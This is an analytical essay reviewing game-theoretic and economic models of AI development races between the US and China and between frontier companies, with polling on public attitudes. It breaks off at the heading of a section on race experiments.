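Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team regards a rival's safe win as equally bad as a disaster.

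In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less relative to cutting safety.

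Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, so that luck in the draw can matter twice as much as giving up all precautions. Their formulas then give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. Halving the enmity lowers the last figure to 23%.

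Full information is dangerous because two teams sometimes learn that they are nearly level. The leading team's safety is then its lead divided by e, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions. Teams that don't know how close they are can't react this way.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to count against this, but the teams in their model can't make agreements, so they can use what they know about each other only to compete. The United States and China could also use it, as the recommendation intends, to check that the other was keeping a promise and to notice when both were getting close to something dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their result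 is a decent reason to worry about a close race in which rivals can see each other's progress, but not a good reason to refuse inspections under a treaty.

A more important assumption for the dispute about China is that no outcome is worse than losing to a hated rival. At e = 1, a disaster and a rival's victory are both worth 0, so the model can't represent the view that human extinction would be much worse than Chinese dominance.

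### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that restriction. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, so they have a stake in the answer. They set out to show that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, and they express the conditions in five quantities:

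- The capability gap Δ is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control C is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, measured against a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- The uncertainty σ is how loosely the result of the race follows from the gap.
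- The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. This logistic curve gives 50% when the states are level and rises towards 100% as the gap grows. A state that races while its rival pauses competes as though it were 0.15 more capable. If the states start level and σ = 0.1, this advantage raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

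Each state then compares its expected payoffs. Write P for its chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. In between, they face the trust dilemma again, in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause and will race otherwise.

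A lead changes the picture, since the leader has less to gain from racing and the follower has more. Working out each side's best reply from the same formulas gives these ranges of C:

| Leader's gap Δ | Both race | Trust problem | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

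Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. In Subversion, the outcome American opponents of a slowdown predict, a careful leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it. This happens when the lead is at least about as large as the boost from racing. With a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time against a racing follower, so it can accept the risk of pausing.

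The last column is more encouraging for people who want a pause. Two evenly matched states must fear a catastrophe a great deal before both pause unconditionally, but they need to fear it much less when one is clearly ahead. A comfortable American lead would therefore make a mutual pause easier to reach.

The thresholds also depend on W and σ. If the states are level and W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If instead σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because giving up safety no longer makes winning much more certain. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ is closer to the amount of luck in the race.

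Because one state always wins, the model's "moratorium" is also a slower way of building superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. When both states pause, one of them still gets there first and enjoys the winner's advantage. A real pause would probably leave some risk, and if it slowed development as much while removing less of the danger, C would have to be higher to justify it. The model also leaves out whatever the loser builds after the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this omission, and they think the room for a moratorium is still limited at present.

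### What experts and voters believe

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% themselves, as a number between existing estimates. They say that the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, but that 38% to 51% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom put the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

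The 15% figure is reasonable as an illustration, but the surveys were about how AI would turn out, and the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous a race is than a pause. If most of the risk would exist either way, 15% is too high. Grace and colleagues' survey also dates from 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that its 2,778 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which many experts would now consider late.

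Roussel and colleagues argue that people are taking the harm from losing control of AI more seriously, which makes a moratorium more plausible. They cite American polls from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and 61% thought it posed risks to humanity, and one from 2025 in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. They also cite government action, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park the same year.

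This argument's claim about governments now looks weak in the United States, where President Trump opposes a slowdown. Polls give more support to its claim about the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an October poll said AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% too slow. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half of those polled said competing with China was highly important.

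Thinking that AI is too fast is different from being willing to lose to China, and the answers depend a good deal on the question:

- Gallup, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% put speed first. These options did not mention China.
- Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
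- In a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, described by Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that the American lead might pass to China.
- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll from September 2026. In it 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

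In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, but half still wanted limits.

So most Americans seem to want safety rules, but they hesitate more when asked to accept a slower pace and a lost lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Among all adults, 43% called this extremely or very important.

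These polls don't give a value for C. A voter who prefers strict rules to a lead over China may think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, or a hundred times as bad. The models also depend on what governments believe, and all of these polls are American.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler formula makes it easier to see what a slowdown has to achieve. Let p be a country's chance of winning the race and r the total risk of a catastrophe, whichever side causes it. With W and C defined as before, the country's expected payoff is

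(1 − r) × [1 − (1 − p)W] − rC.

The first part is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of winning or losing safely. The second part is the expected harm from catastrophe. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, with W set at 0.7.

| Choice | p | r | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7905 − 0.15C |
| Slow down, losing much ground | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6840 − 0.05C |
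| Slow down, losing little ground | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8170 − 0.05C |
| Slow down, with no gain in safety | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6120 − 0.15C |

If slowing down loses the country a lot of ground, it beats racing only if C is greater than 1.065, meaning that a catastrophe is at least slightly worse than a safe win is good. Many people would readily accept that. If the country loses only a little ground, slowing down is better whatever C is, because the higher chance of avoiding catastrophe more than makes up for the lower chance of winning. If the total risk doesn't fall, slowing down is always worse.

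The outcome depends far more on r than people arguing about the American lead usually assume. If C is 10, giving up a third of the chance of winning is worthwhile once the total risk falls from 15% to a little over 13%. For someone who thinks a loss is total (W = 1), the slowdown in the table's second row makes sense only if C is above 1.95.

The three kinds of measure fit into this formula differently. A common rule that bound both countries would lower r and leave p roughly where it was, which is an improvement at any C. A rule for American developers alone would lower their share of r, but it would also give a Chinese developer a better chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, so r might fall by less than its supporters hope. Damaging one developer might lower p without making anybody more careful, as in the bottom row, though p would barely fall if its American rivals were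 close behind. (What companies do when a competitor slows down or drops out is a question for economic models.)

### If the catastrophe comes either way

The case in which r stays the same is the basis of a much gloomier model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that are both able to deploy AGI and are deciding whether to go first. AGI is worth V if it is aligned, which happens with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer damage D. Deploying costs I, and the state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

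- for the state that goes first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that comes second, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

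With S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, a state deploys once V passes 2, although deployment isn't worthwhile until V reaches 12. If D is 100, the state still deploys at 2, although it should wait until 102. Making people more afraid of a catastrophe therefore doesn't help stop the race in this model. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of greater destruction does make it more cautious.

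The problem gets worse if each state believes it is the more careful one. A state that gives itself a 50% chance of aligning its AI and gives its rival 40% has an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference. In the example, this lowers the point at which it deploys from 2 to 0. Amodei's claim that American companies prevent alignment failures that Chinese projects would risk is a belief of this kind. It may well be true, but if leaders in both countries believe this about their own projects, those who fear disaster most will also hurry the most.

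This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that a large enough C always leads both states to pause. The results differ because of one assumption. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it might still win and would then be safe. Tan compares going first with being beaten at that same moment by an equally careful rival, so waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. But in Tan's own equations, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so both states would be safer if they both waited.

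Tan's result applies to the last stage of a race already under way, as Tan notes when discussing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation. In that model, states choose whether to start racing, and restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. Together, the two models suggest that an agreement is much easier to reach early.

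Tan also considers ways out of the race. A state could put up collateral and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate, but the ideal collateral is twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay. A promise to share the prize is more practical in theory. In Tan's example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the value. Inspections would help as long as they showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy. Near the end of the race they could backfire, because a state that saw it was about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

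### A pause under inspection

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between a leader and a follower could last. Many of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In that scenario, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative.

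The follower in the model is six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has less to pick up as it gets closer. If the leader stops completely, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, whereas a follower that relied only on its own research would need six. This matters for how long American companies could safely wait, but the 12 months are an assumption taken from the scenario. Gan calculates from this assumption, not from measurements, that 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader.

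If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7%.

These figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower also finishes, the risk is 99% with a race, 94% with the leader's 12-month pause, and 79% even with a 24-month mutual pause. The risk therefore depends more on whether the winner can make the loser's AI safe than on anything in the agreement, and the model leaves out how the winner would do this.

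Gan also finds that some domestic speed limits could backfire. One such rule requires developers to do their research with a model that is some months old, which resembles Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But with a follower racing alongside, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. This is the best formal support in these papers for the objection about China. This result too depends on the winner removing the danger. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the same rule lowers the total risk slightly, from 99% to 97%.

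#### Why the time to react runs out

Gan assumes that the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. So each is tempted to cheat, and inspectors have to make cheating unattractive.

They don't have to catch every cheat. If the other country catches a secret programme in time, it restarts its own, and the cheat's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught, the cheat can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement. That is enough to deter a government that behaves as the model assumes. It offers less protection against a government that cheats anyway, which would get away with it about two times in three.

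A pause becomes harder to monitor over time because both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have less time to notice, so monitoring has to become more intensive and costs more. After about 19 months, it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

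If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying it, would extend the agreement from 19 months to 25.5. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause, which is much longer than any of these periods, though Gan stresses that his results follow from invented payoffs and aren't forecasts.

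When rivals are more evenly matched, the follower catches up sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic cost of monitoring, an agreement could not begin. If the two are level, a state that cheats takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. Gan and Roussel and colleagues use quite different arguments, but both conclude that a narrow gap makes restraint harder. This gives an American who wants a verified pause some reason to want a clear lead first.

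Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. When Gan replaces the invented risks with the scenario's much higher ones, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart such a deadly race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart the race doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and by about the tenth month monitoring has become too expensive.

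A country could also threaten sabotage instead of a restart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. This would make racing alone much less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the policy could lead to nuclear war, for instance if one side wrongly believed that a data centre was training a forbidden model. They also expect it to work only for a while, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres.

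Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, but inspectors may also learn things that a government wants to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, blame this problem for the rarity of arms control. Katzke and Futerman think it is manageable for superintelligence, because the necessary data centres are too big to hide and governments could keep them separate from the computers that run military AI. They concede that control will be harder if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

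## Economic models: what happens when one company slows or drops out

Several American companies compete with one another, so a measure that slows or removes one of them changes the others' incentives. Models of states leave this out because they treat the United States as a single player that either races or holds back. If the other companies speed up to take the affected company's place, America keeps its lead and nobody is much safer. Both the danger and the lead shrink if they relax instead.

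*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these responses. Its model has three identical companies and no foreign rival, and borrows many illustrative inputs from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*.

### Compute, capability and danger

Each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. A chip can do only one of these at a time, so safety work slows the company down. Tan and others call this slowdown the alignment tax. In Gan's starting case, a company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its compute doubles every six months regardless of how it divides it.

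The race runs from automated programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, the same stretch as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan calls this the takeoff period. AI speeds up the research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of the 18 months and the second half about three.

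Danger has two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds more because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Both kinds of risk rise with capability and fall as safety knowledge builds up. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if none has happened yet, is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger from the current model, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S. That cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

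An extra month therefore lets researchers learn more before the most dangerous stages, but it also exposes the world to existing models for a month longer. At racing speed, the first effect lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by about 0.108, and the second raises it by 0.026. Gan calls the net gain the "value of a month" and puts it at 8.3%.

If companies learned nothing useful from safety research in the time they gained, this value would be negative, and slowing down would only prolong the danger. Amodei made the same objection to a pause in 2023.

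### Why halving research delays arrival by only four months

With Gan's inputs, a company that puts a share x of its compute into capability research finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the company cuts x from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586. That is 2 to the power 1.842, and 1.842 × 12 gives 22.1 months. Halving its research effort therefore delays the company by only about four months.

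One reason is that research has diminishing returns, since a company needs four times the compute to double its pace. If its compute never grew, halving the research share would stretch 18 months to 25.5, not 36. The other reason is that its compute grows, so a slower company reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed, which cuts the 25.5 months to 22.1.

So a company has to cut its research drastically to slow down much. To finish a year later, it must cut its research share from 50% to 7.7%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains a proposal about this severe. The government would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. By Gan's formula, a company with a 5% research share needs about 33 months to finish.

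The AI Futures Project itself points out that a constant share has the drawback of adding most of the extra time early, while the models are still relatively weak. An extra month is worth more near the end, and in Gan's full-speed case three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

### The prize, and the danger that others bear

A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and the companies share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

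If the three companies chose a single speed to maximise their joint profits, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. That is simply the monthly cost of waiting for their money. A company choosing alone demands far more:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. The first term is three times the loss from waiting because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term is the chance of taking the prize from a rival, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole because some company wins the prize however fast they all go.

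| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

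A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt. Gan derives it from the companies' profits alone, without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else or what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. So in the model, the companies would be much better off under a strict rule, but none would follow it voluntarily.

The table doesn't prove that the prize is the main cause of racing. Gan chose the value of κ that makes companies spend 50% of their compute on research, so the model shows how strong the contest must be for that choice to make sense. It isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong. The prize's share of the gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap. If each company first counts all the danger it causes, the prize explains only 39%.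 The average is 65%.

Full publication would remove both causes. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance and endanger all of them equally. In the model, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and either practice restores some of the competition.

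In the model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, because its audits leave each company free to choose how much of its compute to put into research. The audits could still make the race safer. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing companies would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

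Gan concludes that racing companies would cancel out part of the extra safety by going faster. This effect is probably too strong in the model, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs. The companies in the model therefore stop serving customers altogether and lose nothing by it. A real company that has to pay for its data centres could not do that.

### The 75% and other borrowed inputs

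The 75% is again an assumption. The AI Futures Project chose it "for the sake of example", along with the 18 months, the three companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under a good system of risk assessment. Its researchers say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan treats a 75% chance of catastrophe as the upper end of a range and also works out a case with 25%. In that case, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The companies would jointly choose a research share of 0.72%, still very low. The prize explains less of the gap, 44% on average.

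No value of κ makes a 50% research share a sensible choice if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and companies gain more by hurrying through. No value works either if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the danger that companies ignore would push them past 50% even without a prize. The same problem arises if a year's pause at the start would leave a risk of more than about 49%, or if models already in use cause more than about 79% of the danger.

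Companies could still race despite these failures. If the effect of a head start stays at its original strength, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their compute into research. Surveys of AI researchers also give median risks of 5% to 10%, below the 11.8% limit. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be riskier, but someone who accepts the median even for that case would expect companies to race hard with or without a prize for coming first.

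### When one company holds back

If one of the three companies cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06% on its own, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

With a 35% research share, the arrival formula gives a finish time of about 20 months for the two rivals, instead of 18. Even though one company has almost stopped, American AI as a whole is delayed, and its lead reduced, by only about two months.

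Most of the safety gain comes from nearly eliminating the restrained company's own third of the danger, rather than from this small delay. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, the total chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowdown lowers it by only four more points. The result therefore depends heavily on Gan's assumption that each company is a separate source of danger. If the danger came mainly from the most capable model, whoever built it, one company's restraint would achieve much less.

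Rivals could even speed up. When one company slows, the others' chances of winning improve. If the prize is large, they then have more to lose in a catastrophe and become more cautious, but if it is small, the better odds can make speed more attractive. When one of N evenly matched companies slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps without winning, which is three times with three companies and 15 times with five. Gan's starting case is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one company, only to a large one.

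Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint. In their model too, companies divide resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, explains that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a company that can drop its promise whenever a rival pulls ahead gives that rival little reason to slow down.

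They also find that with enough competitors, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive can therefore sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone while still building as fast as possible. But an executive who wanted rules only to keep out new competitors could behave the same way.

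### What rivals can see

In Gan's model each company picks one research share for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and danger arises only when the more capable company gets ahead of it. Profits rise at rate α with a company's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. What the companies do depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

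- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and endless racing can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies would both be better off pacing than racing. But a company with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make it race. Better safety research makes the technology less dangerous, and it also makes restraint easier to sustain, because faster safety progress lowers both boundaries.

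In this model the danger depends only on the leader, so if two companies are tied and one stops while the other keeps racing, the danger stays the same. This is the main difference from Gan's model, where a company that stops removes its own share of the danger. Reality is probably between the two models, because each company can lose control of its own models, but the most capable ones are likely to be the most dangerous.

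Companies often use new models internally for some time before releasing them, so a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before a rival can see a new model is short enough. Under their formula, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard as above, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Companies that are less afraid of a disaster therefore have to be able to check on each other sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which is also the first of Amodei's three steps.

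*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models companies that cannot restart after stopping. The danger in the model comes from developing AI, not from using it, so it ends when both companies stop. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will then want to stop too. They still go further than they would without rivalry. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, two companies stop after about 1 unit of progress if they always split the market equally, but can go on to about 3.5 if their market shares depend on who is ahead.

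If each company takes too long to detect that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens when each thinks the other is too likely to be reckless. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company that expects to find out quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. This problem disappears only when detection becomes fast enough.

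### When one company disappears

A company may drop out involuntarily because a government blacklists it or a court bankrupts it. In Gan's main version, the two remaining companies cut their research to 11%, finish after 27.7 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe. Taken at face value, these figures mean that losing a company would reduce the danger slightly more than one company's voluntary restraint does, and would delay American AI by nearly ten months.

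Those numbers depend on how Gan divides up the danger. In Gan's model, the total danger at any given speed is the same however many companies there are. When one of three companies disappears, each remaining company's share rises from a third to half, which makes it more careful. In reality, though, bankrupting one company doesn't make another company's models more dangerous.

In a second version of Gan's model, each company's own danger stays fixed, and the reduction in hazard that a company demands for a month's delay falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5%. If we interpolate between Gan's results, the two remaining companies would use about 35% of their compute for research and finish after about 20 months. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to about 56%, but mostly because there would be one fewer company where a catastrophe could start.

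The effect depends heavily on which company disappears. In this model, removing a careful company that had already cut its research to the common-rule level lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 57% to about 56%. Gan doesn't count what the other companies might have learned from its safety research.

Gan also assumes that the missing company's compute disappears with it. In practice, its rivals would probably rent its data centres, hire its staff and serve its customers. If the two survivors split its chips equally and still spent 35% on research, they would finish in just under 18 months, slightly sooner than before, so American AI would not be delayed.

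Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed, which is closer to that situation. They find that when the same resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, so a merger could make the race safer even if no computing power were lost. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also reduce the risk, because companies put some of the extra into safety.

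The models therefore give some support to the idea that fewer competitors would be safer. They give much less support to damaging a particular company, since a bankruptcy might lose the safety staff that an orderly merger could keep. More competition also doesn't always lead to earlier deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may deploy AI too early in order to gain an advantage, but may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience.

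### Adding China to the model

All the companies in Gan's model are domestic. The simplest way to add a Chinese competitor is to treat it as a deadline that limits how long American companies can take. The table combines the arrival formula with the risks Gan reports for different research shares when every American company follows the same rule.

| Research share | Delay compared with racing | Chance of catastrophe |
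|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 75% |
| 25% | 4 months | 66% |
| 10% | 10 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 12 months | 47% |
| 5% | 15 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 6% |

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, which is also the figure in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If that is right, an American rule could use the whole year and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. This is a large reduction, but well under half of the reduction from a common rule without a deadline. The table also leaves out any danger from Chinese AI, and a Chinese company that went on to finish at full speed would add to the total risk.

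Alternatively, suppose that one of Gan's three companies is Chinese and that an American law slows the other two to 0.06%. If the Chinese company carries on at 50%, the total chance of catastrophe is about 39%, much lower than with all three racing. But the Chinese company finishes more than four years before the others. This is still a success in Gan's model, where it doesn't matter which company wins. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would consider it a disaster.

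If American companies published all their AI research, they would have less reason to race each other, but Chinese companies would get the findings too. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research published under an international agreement. It considers full publication less attractive if only the United States does it, though it notes that the difference would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway.

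Lifland's fallback is to resume development if China keeps racing. Companies in Gan's model can't do this, because each keeps the same research share throughout. But the model suggests that an American company could restart quickly, because its stock of chips would have kept growing while it waited.

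## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Economists and game theorists have to assume how competitors would weigh speed against safety, but experimenters can observe what people choose in a simplified race when their pay depends on how well they do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of this kind about AI, an online game that 340 people completed in pairs. Han had funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter.

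### The race game

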